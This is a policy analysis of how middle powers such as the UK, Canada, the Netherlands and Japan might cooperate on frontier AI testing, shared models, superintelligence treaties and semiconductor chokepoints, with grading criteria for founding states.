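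As a next step, Taylor and Tan propose an international public-private laboratory to train open base models, which companies such as Mistral and Cohere could adapt. They estimate that this would let those companies move up to 70% of their spending on pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, to specialised models and distribution. Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* outlines a 36-month path for a small coalition, with pilots in green energy trade, the valuation of nature and biosecurity monitoring. Apertus shows that institutions in several countries can serve a model together, but it is much weaker evidence that they could train a competitive one. Taylor and Tan say that closing the gap with the frontier needs bolder action.

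Estimates of the money required differ so widely because they cover different things.

| What members would pay for | Estimated need | Money in sight |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, several billion within a few years | More than €20 billion in EU commitments to AI computing of all kinds |
| Industrial AI, including compute, energy, chips and deployment | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Tens of billions |
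| A full frontier programme among allied democracies, as Leicht proposes | About $500 billion over four years | No dedicated budget |
| Serving an existing open model | Small in comparison, rising with use | Capacity that Apertus's partners already provide |

The blueprint is affordable if the only cost counted is a single training run, but a frontier developer also pays for failed experiments, staff, data and the next run, which usually costs more. Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Brookings puts the cost of its own programme far above what the most plausible European and national funding instruments can provide.

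Governments have more power as customers than as funders. One per cent of the EU's public purchasing would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for its gigafactories. But that €20 billion already pays for things public services need, so a hospital that has to buy European software must still get software that works.

This job needs the EU for its market and money, and Japan and South Korea for robotics, memory chips and manufacturing data. Together they would still depend on American hardware. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which exposes it to American export controls.

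Time may be a worse problem than money. The OECD post forecast five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The European Commission opened its tender only in July 2026, and Brookings doesn't expect the first site to operate until roughly mid-2028. By then frontier models will have improved considerably. A coalition could spend billions on a general model and find that its members' citizens prefer a free Chinese one.

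Defenders of the project reply that members would value control over a model more than its raw ability. A health service, for example, may accept a somewhat weaker model if it can inspect the system, keep patient data in the country and be sure that no foreign government will switch it off. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and power grids but much less so for a general-purpose model, because members could get most of the same protection by running someone else's open-weight model on their own computers. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also favours partnerships around complementary strengths over pursuing an AI independence that middle powers cannot reach.

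A small founding group could therefore begin by jointly hosting one or two open-weight models. It would choose and test the models, and keep enough computing capacity ready to run essential services if a supplier withdrew.

### Restricting superintelligence

Some advocates think neither of these jobs addresses the main danger, which is that superintelligence could escape human control or give its owner power over every other country. In their view, even a good testing service would only show that disaster was getting closer, and a shared frontier model might bring it sooner. They want middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

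In 2025, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and colleagues set out a treaty meant to give a group of middle powers enough weight to compete in the AI race or halt it, without the superpowers' consent at the outset. The treaty follows from the same team's *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which found that a middle power acting alone has little chance of doing either. A co-author posting as eva b summarised the treaty on LessWrong.

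Members would accept limits on dangerous AI research at home and verification of their compliance. They would also impose comprehensive export controls on the hardware and software that AI depends on, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If an outside country pursued more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. The treaty would set these red lines and penalties in advance, so outside countries would know what to expect. All members would act at the same time, so a country that retaliated would have to spread its retaliation across the whole group.

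Under the most drastic clause, members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would allow them to claim a right to use force against it in self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and many international lawyers doubt that it extends to an attack that has not begun. Extending it to a research programme would be even more contentious. The clause would also deter some governments that might otherwise accept the trade measures.

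None of these obligations would apply until signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. This threshold would let a government show its commitment by signing early, without having to impose sanctions while the group was still too weak for them to matter. Each new member is then meant to make it harder to stay outside, until one superpower joins and leaves the other isolated.

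The treaty's leverage comes from the chip supply chain. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points to the chokepoints at TSMC, ASML and Nvidia and adds that satellites can spot large data centres. The supply chain makes the Netherlands indispensable, and South Korea and Japan nearly so. Taiwan matters just as much but would have trouble signing. To meet the population half of the threshold, the treaty also needs at least one very populous member, such as India.

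This leverage will not last. The treaty's designers expect the superpowers to develop domestic supply chains within a few years if others cut them off. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips may make monitoring impossible in about the same time.

The secretariat might cost no more than a testing institute, but the trade measures would be expensive. ASML and the Korean memory makers would lose important customers. Members would also restrict their own access to American and Chinese AI services, imposing on themselves much of what the US Commerce Department imposed on them in June 2026. A government would have to be very worried about superintelligence to accept these measures, and few have said that they are. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have, according to Miotti, warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, but a finance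 ministry would find it much harder to act on such a warning than lawmakers did to issue it.

The United States could also split the group. The treaty depends on members absorbing retaliation together, but Washington negotiates with them separately. It could threaten one with tariffs, offer another privileged access to models, and remind a third how much it depends on American troops. Each government might then decide that leaving early was safer than being the last to hold out. China also has its own ways to put pressure on members.

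In an online exchange about the proposal, one of its authors conceded the point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but argued that conviction matters more, because a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even a successful American superintelligence would end its country's independence. This is a plausible account of motives, but it makes the treaty depend on a belief that most candidate governments don't yet hold. Heavy exit penalties might also discourage them from joining.

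The exchange also raised the possibility that leaders in Washington or Beijing who thought they were two to five years from superintelligence might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. The author agreed, and said this was the reason for including the self-defence clause. This is alarming because the treaty may need a credible military threat just when the superpowers are most determined.

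In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose instead a coalition led by the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. An Executive Council, initially just those two countries, would govern by unanimous consent, and a technical body would track chips and inspect how operators use them.

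MIRI's limits apply to the total number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, because training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that many. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

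Scher and colleagues put the United States and China first because partial restraint would gain little time. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), their agreement, like the middle-power treaty, includes sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations. The middle-power treaty is also meant to push countries into a verification system like MIRI's.

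The proposals differ over who has to act first. MIRI's proposal needs the consent of the American and Chinese governments, which don't want to give it, and MIRI says the political will does not exist. The Associated Press reports that Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the grounds that this would help China catch up. Middle powers could start without his consent, but would then have to coerce both superpowers. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would also need Washington and Beijing to agree, in this case on a "verified slowdown" that spreads development over perhaps a decade.

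History supports MIRI's sequence better. The middle-power proposal cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for trade restrictions, but Washington and Moscow backed both. Middle powers did create the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. But that treaty binds only its members and places no embargo on states that stay out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also finds that plans for an international AI agency or monopoly face obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. It suggests a much smaller first step, bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety.

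### Required members and the order of work

| Job | Members it cannot do without | Main cost | Most serious weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reporting | Britain and the EU, with Japan and Singapore close behind | Perhaps $100–400 million a year | Developers control access to closed models |
| Building and sharing AI | The EU, Japan and South Korea | From modest hosting costs to several hundred billion dollars | The frontier moves faster than the coalition can build |
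| Restricting superintelligence | The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, one very populous state, and some arrangement with Taiwan | Lost trade and retaliation | The superpowers can press members one by one |

Japan belongs in all three rows, and so does the EU if the Netherlands acts through it on export controls. The three jobs would conflict if one body did them all from the start, though the overlap in members might tempt the founders to try it. Developers would hesitate to show an unreleased model to an institution that was building a competitor. A body also could not credibly campaign against superintelligence while racing to catch up with the companies that want to build it. A government that wanted only safety reports might also refuse to sign a charter that mentioned embargoes.

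Testing and incident reporting are the best place to start. They are cheap, members benefit without taking anything from one another, and part of the work can begin without permission from Washington or a developer. Governments are also closer to agreeing on them than on the other options. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

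Joint testing would also help with the other two jobs. Before members hosted an open-weight model for their hospitals, they would want to know what it could do and where it failed, and a joint team could tell them. Governments that bought AI together could write the same tests into their contracts. A treaty on superintelligence would need people who can recognise dangerous research and check how others use their chips, and such people are scarce. Test results might also do more than written arguments to persuade a doubtful finance ministry that superintelligence needs limits.

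Starting small is risky because ASML's leverage may shrink as China develops its own machines, and large computing sites take years to build. The institution could also end up only publishing guidance that nobody has to follow. To guard against this, its founders could agree at the start on what would trigger a new programme, and let willing members join it without waiting for the rest. For example, another sudden loss of access might trigger shared hosting, and a joint finding that a model can automate most AI research might oblige members to open talks on binding limits.

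Wong has suggested a similar progression. In October 2026 he called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). The incident-reporting pilot he proposed two weeks later is much smaller, and a handful of governments could begin it with their existing staff.

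## Measuring what a founding state brings

Almost any government could join a voluntary pilot on incident reports, but the founders of a permanent institution need partners that supply what the others lack. Assessing six things separately would identify these partners better than a single ranking of national AI strength, because the Netherlands and Singapore, for example, would be useful for different reasons.

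### Six measures and how to grade them

| Measure | Indicator | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Testing expertise | Technical staff who have tested frontier models before release | Publications of the national AI security institute and reports on joint exercises |
| Compute and energy | AI computing capacity in the country, and grid power available for more | The United Nations panel's cluster figures; grid operators' forecasts |
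| Models and researchers | Recent notable models, and leading researchers working in the country | Stanford AI Index; citation counts |
| Control of a chokepoint | World market share in an input, and legal power to license its export | Company reports; export-control law |
| Money for several years | Sums that the legislature has approved beyond the current year | Budget laws and tender documents |
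| Standing to convene | Governments that acted on a proposal the state made or hosted | Joint statements, and what signatories did afterwards |

A state gets a high grade on a measure if it has the asset, its government can commit the asset to a joint body, and few other candidates could supply it. It gets a medium grade if a company or a foreign government could block the asset's use, or if several other candidates also have it. Anything weaker gets a low grade. The scale is rough, but it requires founders to consider who controls an asset as well as who has it.

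Founders should not add the grades up, because a testing institute gains little from a member's wafer factories. They should also count each asset only once. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and counts a country's position in each once, however many of its firms supply it. Founders should likewise count ASML once, even though both the Netherlands and the EU could claim credit for it.

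### Where the figures mislead

Membership of the international network of AI security institutes is weak evidence of testing expertise, because an institute can take part in a joint exercise on a public model without ever having examined a model before release. Even an institute that has had pre-release access may be unable to pass it on to a new organisation.

Data centres are easy to overrate because the host state may control little more than the land, the permits and the electricity. Liu points out that the US government can use the CLOUD Act to obtain data from servers abroad if an American company owns them. A locally owned data centre is still exposed to American export rules if it uses Nvidia chips, as Noetra in Japan will.

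That exposure is wider under the written rule than in practice. *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese exporters (Hamamoto, 2026), says the written US rule on advanced AI chips covers every destination. The Commerce Department says it enforces the licence requirement only for certain destinations and companies. An allied data centre may therefore get its chips without a licence because of an enforcement policy that Washington could change quickly. Spare electricity is harder for an outsider to cut off, so it may be the more reliable half of this measure.

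Counts of notable models give a useful national model the same weight as a frontier model. The research group Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list, but Brookings does not rate Korean systems as highly as the best American and Chinese ones. Researchers are just as hard to count, because DeepMind's London staff add to Britain's total but work for Google.

Governments tend to deliver less money than they announce. In February 2025 the EU set out an ambition of €20 billion for its AI gigafactories, but the public money now on offer is at most half that, and roughly half of it comes from the EU itself. Founders should count only what a legislature has approved, and give more weight to money that covers several years, because a new body can't hire good specialists on one-year budgets.

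Attendance figures overstate what the hosts of international meetings achieve. The leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway hosted in October 2026, for example, produced no announced participants for Singapore's incident-reporting pilot. A better measure is how many governments later change what they do, although the host can rarely prove that it caused the change.

### The inputs American companies need

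Supporters of middle-power cooperation often base their argument on chokepoints, so this measure needs the most care. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the American technology industry with wafers, chip-making materials, lithography machines, optics, measuring instruments, other production equipment and memory. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but its manufacturers can't make and finish them without these inputs.

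A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Purifying silicon is specialised work, and Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest producer of the raw material. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the surface, and the factory repeats these steps for each layer.

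The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, builds about 70 a year. Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that a laser from the German firm Trumpf produces the light by striking droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors that only Zeiss, another German company, can make. Germany therefore has a chokepoint too, because the Dutch machines depend on German parts.

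High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without enough of it, an expensive AI chip sits idle much of the time. South Korea's hold on this market is weaker than ASML's on lithography, because the American company Micron also makes such memory.

Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, sets three tests for a chokepoint: it has few substitutes, newcomers struggle to enter the market, and engineers can't easily design around it. ASML passes all three. Developing extreme ultraviolet lithography cost tens of billions of dollars by some estimates, and much of the skill needed to run the machines exists only in the heads of ASML's engineers. Canon has invested for years in an alternative that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too soon.

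### How American rules reach machines made abroad

ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands, but the US government can restrict where they are exported. The "de minimis" rule covers a foreign product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule applies based on how a product was made, so it can cover a machine with no American parts.

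The US Commerce Department's export-control office extended this rule to more chip-making equipment in December 2024. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), specified equipment bound for China can fall under American control in three ways:

- The maker produced it directly with certain American technology or software.
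- It came from a factory whose main equipment is itself a product of such technology.
- It contains a component, such as a chip, from a factory of that kind.

The last condition is the broadest. American tools are so common in chip factories that the Bureau presumes every chip was made with at least one of them. A single control chip can therefore bring a whole lithography machine under American rules.

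The 2024 rule generally exempts equipment shipped from listed partner countries, whose governments can impose their own controls. Hamamoto counts 33 such countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. But the exemption depends on both where the machine is shipped from and where its maker is headquartered. A Japanese company that ships a tool from a subsidiary in Southeast Asia may still need an American licence.

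The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would make these exemptions much less secure. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls on sales to China, a deadline Washington could extend once by up to 90 days. Washington would then have to claim jurisdiction over covered equipment from any ally that had not complied. As introduced in April, the bill covers all of ASML's immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light, and restricts repairs and software updates at many Chinese factories.

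The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that supporters have since tied the bill to the annual defence bill, but that it may be delayed until 2027 because Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers it too broad. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the bill could also hurt Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

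### Whether a chokepoint gives its host leverage

The Carnegie paper by Winter-Levy and co-authors advises middle powers to look for chokepoints, which it argues are valuable in almost every future and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. In its Chokepoint World scenario, a supplier the United States can't replace might keep its access to the best models. Chatham House's paper on sovereign AI likewise calls ASML a "geopolitical bargaining chip".

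Brookings warns against using these positions to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. In its view, mutual dependence should encourage restraint on all sides. Carnegie also wants interdependence to make Washington reluctant to cut anyone off, but the two papers differ on how openly to pursue leverage. The harder problem for both is that dependence may not restrain Washington at all if it doesn't believe an ally would ever withhold anything.

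Dylan tested this by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about the export talks of 2022 to 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling advanced immersion machines to China. At first the Dutch seemed to have influence. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, in October 2022, and called this a down payment to show that it would share the cost. The Dutch agreed to controls in January 2023 but did not impose them until June.

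The interviews suggest that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that American officials would not have restricted their own companies unless they expected this to slow Chinese chipmaking. The Americans could have used the foreign direct product rule, which one official called a "pistol on the table", from the start. They appear to have held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former American officials named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

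This is probably the best direct evidence on the question, but former American officials have some reason to play down another country's influence. The talks also concerned sales to China, so they don't show whether the Dutch could have protected their own access to American AI. Some officials did worry that allies would design American parts out of their machines. That threat would take effect slowly, but it may be more believable than a sudden embargo because a company could carry it out without cutting off its customers.

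An embargo on American customers would be hard for the Dutch to sustain, mainly because ASML's supply chain runs through the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, other key work takes place in Connecticut and San Jose, and the company builds its extreme ultraviolet machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Washington could block any of these. The foreign direct product rule is a lesser obstacle. It can't force a sale, so it would not by itself prevent the Netherlands from withholding machines.

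Dylan concludes that a middle power that controls an asset has real leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace that asset, would lose more than the middle power if supply were cut off, and could not break the middle power's resistance by escalating. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two. A group that included Germany, Japan and South Korea could do more damage to the American chip industry and share the losses, but it would still depend on American software, parts and military protection.

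Leverage also weakens with use. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use or threaten such leverage only once before others diversify away from it. Farrell's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) adds that if countries collect chokepoints to protect themselves, others feel threatened and do the same, which leaves all of them less secure.

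The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises middle powers to build leverage in a few chosen areas while staying committed to open markets, a middle position that suits a founding group. A chokepoint is useful to the founders because it makes a member harder to exclude and brings technical knowledge into the group, but they should not plan to use it as a weapon. Even with ASML, the Netherlands gets only a medium grade on the scale above.

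### Why a company's chokepoint is not its government's

The Dutch grade would be medium even without American rules, because ASML is a private company. The government can refuse an export licence, but that power does not let it direct ASML's sales or trade the company's machines for access to AI models. ASML's managers answer to shareholders, who want the company to sell to as many customers as possible.

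The Dutch government and ASML clashed in 2023 over shipments to China. New licences let ASML keep shipping immersion machines there until January 2024, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Dylan found that the scale of the shipments surprised the government. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, and the government revoked some of the licences in January 2024. If the Dutch government did not know how many machines its most important company was shipping, other governments may also overestimate their control over their companies.

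Liu and Turobov distinguish between supply chain activities that belong to companies headquartered in a country and those that take place on its soil. Swiss companies have positions in nine elements of the supply chain, but only one of these activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are on Vietnam's territory. The Swiss government could pass laws that bind a head office, and Vietnam could inspect or tax a foreign-owned factory, but neither the head office nor the factory is enough to establish government control.

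Newman (2026) goes further in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, arguing that private companies, more than states, now drive the contest over AI. Nvidia's market value, for example, exceeds Japan's annual economic output. This is a poor measure of power because it compares the price of a company with a year's production. Newman also accepts that states still have influence, as the June 2026 order showed when one letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline. But most middle powers have no comparable power over the companies that matter to them. Before crediting a candidate with control of a chokepoint, the founders should ask which law would let its government act, and whether the government has ever used that law against the wishes of the company involved.

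### Capacity and willingness

The six measures mostly describe capacity, meaning what a state could contribute. Founders should separately grade willingness, meaning what a state will give up for a joint body. A state that will lend twenty good testers for three years is more useful than one with a famous laboratory it has no interest in sharing.

Liu and Turobov distinguish government policies that fund, restrict, monitor, require or facilitate an activity from those that merely "aspire", which state a goal without a means of reaching it. A signed declaration usually belongs in the second group. Officials can still quote it back to a reluctant minister, but signing it requires almost nothing of a state.

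A government shows stronger commitment when it gives up money, staff or freedom of action. It might appropriate funds for several years, lend named specialists, or change its law so that its institute can share confidential test results. The help that Germany, Japan and Spain gave the UN scientific panel is better evidence than a speech, but supporting one report is a much smaller commitment than funding an organisation every year.

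Brookings contrasts two European projects that show why commitment matters. Airbus, the aircraft manufacturer, had its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivering a product, and launch customers that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a shared European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. Its members were capable, but none had committed to a result, and the project produced years of standards work but no rival to the American cloud companies.

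Founders must also consider what a government is willing to do, since heavy spending on national AI may be a poor guide to its interest in a joint safety body. According to Stanford FSI, debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on large-scale dangers that countries share. Many governments are more concerned about dependence on foreign suppliers, and might pay for a data centre but not for a team that tests models on behalf of ten countries.

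The Dutch government shows that a state's willingness can vary with the task. In September 2026 it published the leaders' call for mandatory testing. Two months later it described the MATCH Act's reach over ASML as unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*), and the trade minister planned his own talks in Washington. The Netherlands might well help to found a testing institute, but it would be reluctant to join a superintelligence treaty that required it to cut off ASML's sales to China, which it is working hard to protect.

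## The United Kingdom and Canada

Britain and Canada have no equivalent of ASML, so they have little they could withhold from the United States. They could instead bring people to a founding group. Britain has the most experienced government testers of frontier AI outside the United States, and Canada has a prime minister who has built much of his foreign policy around cooperation among middle powers.

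| Measure | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Testing expertise | High: its institute examined Mythos before release | Medium: a small institute that several candidates could match |
| Compute and energy | Low: expensive power and long waits for the grid | Medium: hydropower and a cold climate, which the Nordic countries also have |
| Models and researchers | Medium: Google owns the leading laboratory | Medium: a strong academic base and Cohere, but no frontier developer |
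| Control of a chokepoint | Low | Low |
| Money for several years | Medium: substantial, but meant for national projects | Medium: substantial, but meant mostly for national projects |
| Standing to convene | Medium: strong with experts, less tested without the great powers | Medium: very active in 2026, with few results so far |

The nearest thing to a British chokepoint is Arm, a Cambridge company whose designs are used in many data-centre processors, including some of Nvidia's. But SoftBank of Japan owns most of Arm, whose shares trade in New York.

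### What the AI Security Institute can offer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023. In 2025 AISI reported an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Britain alone therefore already funds an institute approaching the scale of a joint testing service with 200 specialists.

AISI tests the most powerful models before their developers release them. According to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In April 2026 its evaluation showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted to learn how AISI had carried out the evaluation. Britain has also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an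 advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments.

AISI gets its access to closed models through agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The agreements are voluntary, and the US government can override them. When Washington restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, it cut off AISI too, Coleman and Lawrence write in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. AISI's high grade is therefore for its staff, whom the British government can lend to anyone. Its access to closed models would get only a medium grade.

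Coleman and Lawrence nevertheless call safety capability Britain's main strategic leverage, which seems too strong. The United States has its own testing institute, and the June order suggests that officials did not expect to lose much without AISI's help. The developers may value AISI more, because it finds flaws before their customers do. That gives Britain a good reputation and some goodwill among the developers, but neither kept its testers connected in June.

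### From Kendall to Burnham

On 28 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work with other middle powers, such as France, Germany and Canada, on AI security. She promised that Britain would publish best practice on testing at the July meeting of AI security institutes. She also insisted that this would not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, whose five largest cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute.

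Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister eight weeks later. Andy Burnham replaced him on 20 July and broke up Kendall's department, which had housed AISI. In his first speech, Burnham noted that he was the sixth person in ten years to become prime minister, according to ECFR's *Middle powerhouse* (2026). Partners may reasonably wonder how long a British minister's promise will last. But the institutes completed their testing guidance in July, with Britain coordinating. Technical commitments seem to outlast British ministers, which is a good reason to make AISI responsible for any British contribution.

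Burnham has since created a cross-departmental AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs it, and Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, runs it. The government says it is modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, which had a ring-fenced budget, quick ministerial approval and a goal it could measure in doses bought and delivered. The AI Taskforce has no comparably clear goal. It could focus on getting civil servants to use chatbots, or it could decide what Britain wants from other countries and what it will offer in return.

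Some of the money is already going to companies. Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm, taking stakes in start-ups to help them grow (Bennett School, 2026). The government set aside up to £500 million for it in 2025. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. That investment may be good industrial policy, but it is an odd use of a fund meant for sovereignty, and it does little for a joint institution.

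Britain is weakest on compute. The government has a target of 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but industrial electricity costs about three times as much as in the United States, and in extreme cases projects face waits of fifteen years for a grid connection. Much shorter delays can still send an investor elsewhere. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate by Carnegie researchers that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because connecting it takes ten months longer.

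### Coordinating middle powers or bargaining for access

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help advance that cooperation. Bennett School (2025) had already called on Britain to lead a coalition of middle powers in developing compatible AI standards.

*What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (Chatham House, July 2026) gives the clearest reasoning for this advice. For twenty years British governments assumed that closeness to Washington would secure technology, investment and influence. But a deal signed during Donald Trump's state visit, which promised £150 billion of investment, is reportedly on hold, and the June controls showed that access to models could stop at short notice. Dozens of other countries have the same worry. Chatham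 House therefore argues that Britain should build enough computing capacity at home to run its critical services, and offer any surplus to its start-ups and universities and to a technology stack shared by middle powers. The Sovereign AI unit could also invest in open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth. Chatham House does not want Britain to break with the United States, where the best models and most of the compute remain.

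Coleman and Lawrence, a university public affairs manager and a former Treasury adviser, think the taskforce should instead try to win guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament. American developers are short of sites, electricity and public tolerance for new data centres. Britain could host the centres on favourable terms in return for guaranteed access. If the US government restricted supply again, companies with billions invested in Britain would have a reason to lobby against it.

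Coleman and Lawrence would also have AISI work on ways for the United States and China to verify that neither is secretly training models beyond an agreed limit. They compare this to a speed camera and name Amodo, a Sheffield company, as a possible supplier of the hardware. An expanded AISI biology laboratory would add expertise in an area where both countries see a danger. If the two countries negotiated a slowdown, Britain would have expertise both needed.

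The plan's verification proposal is stronger than its proposal to host data centres in exchange for access. Hosting would require power and grid connections, and Britain is short of both. A developer's guarantee of access would also probably offer little protection, since a contract cannot exempt a company from an export-control order. Anthropic had strong reasons to lobby against the June controls, and they still lasted almost three weeks.

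But a coalition could not have lifted the controls either. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) concedes that Britain needs the United States and China on board to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI. It recommends using Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Both great powers belong to the G20, which works by consensus. Britain could therefore use the meetings to find partners, but could hardly create a new institution there over American objections.

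The two camps agree more than their headlines suggest. Both want Britain to have enough capacity of its own to keep critical services running, and Coleman and Lawrence would run open-source models on it as a fallback. They also want Britain to convene the democracies that hold chokepoints, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and see the G20 as one place to do it.

The real conflict between the plans is over AISI. A government that treats its testers as a bargaining asset will want to limit who sees their findings, while a joint institution needs the testers to share them. Britain may not have to choose for the first year or two. AISI could give partners its methods and the results from its tests of open-weight models without breaking any agreement with a developer. It could share results on closed models only once the developers consented.

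### Carney's speech at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Mark Carney described the state of the world as "a rupture, not a transition" and warned that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu", as Pearls and Irritations' *Middle-power diplomacy* recounts. He did not define the term "middle power".

Carney said little about AI in the speech. He worried that countries would have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the companies that own the largest cloud data centres, and he wanted like-minded democracies to work together to avoid that choice. RUSI bases its case for a British–Canadian partnership on this dilemma, since both countries lack scale.

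Carney called for coalitions that form "issue by issue" among partners with enough in common to act. William Hague (2026), the former British foreign secretary, takes up this idea in his own plan for middle powers. The approach suits a testing body, because Canada and Japan can test a model together without agreeing about trade or Ukraine. It is less helpful for making that body last, because a coalition built around one issue can dissolve when leaders move on to the next. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada helped to start, lasted only four years on its own.

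### Canada's researchers and its money

Researchers in Canada helped invent modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton did much of his work on neural networks in Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, built a large research community in Montreal. Bengio also runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems. Canada's best-known developer, Cohere, sells models to businesses and governments.

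The Canadian AI Safety Institute is much smaller than AISI. Canada's 2024 budget gave it C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Ottawa has committed far more to computing, with C$705 million for a new supercomputing system and nearly C$342 million more to expand computing for researchers, according to The Logic. It also plans to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to a headline linked in Nichols (2026), *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, which would be more than thirty times what the safety institute was promised. Canada's leaders talk a great deal about safety, but their spending plans suggest that they mainly want an AI industry.

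A partnership with Britain could make up for some of this. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed a 2024 agreement between their institutes (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). They will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and work on security standards that both countries can recognise. They also agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, but did not commit to either.

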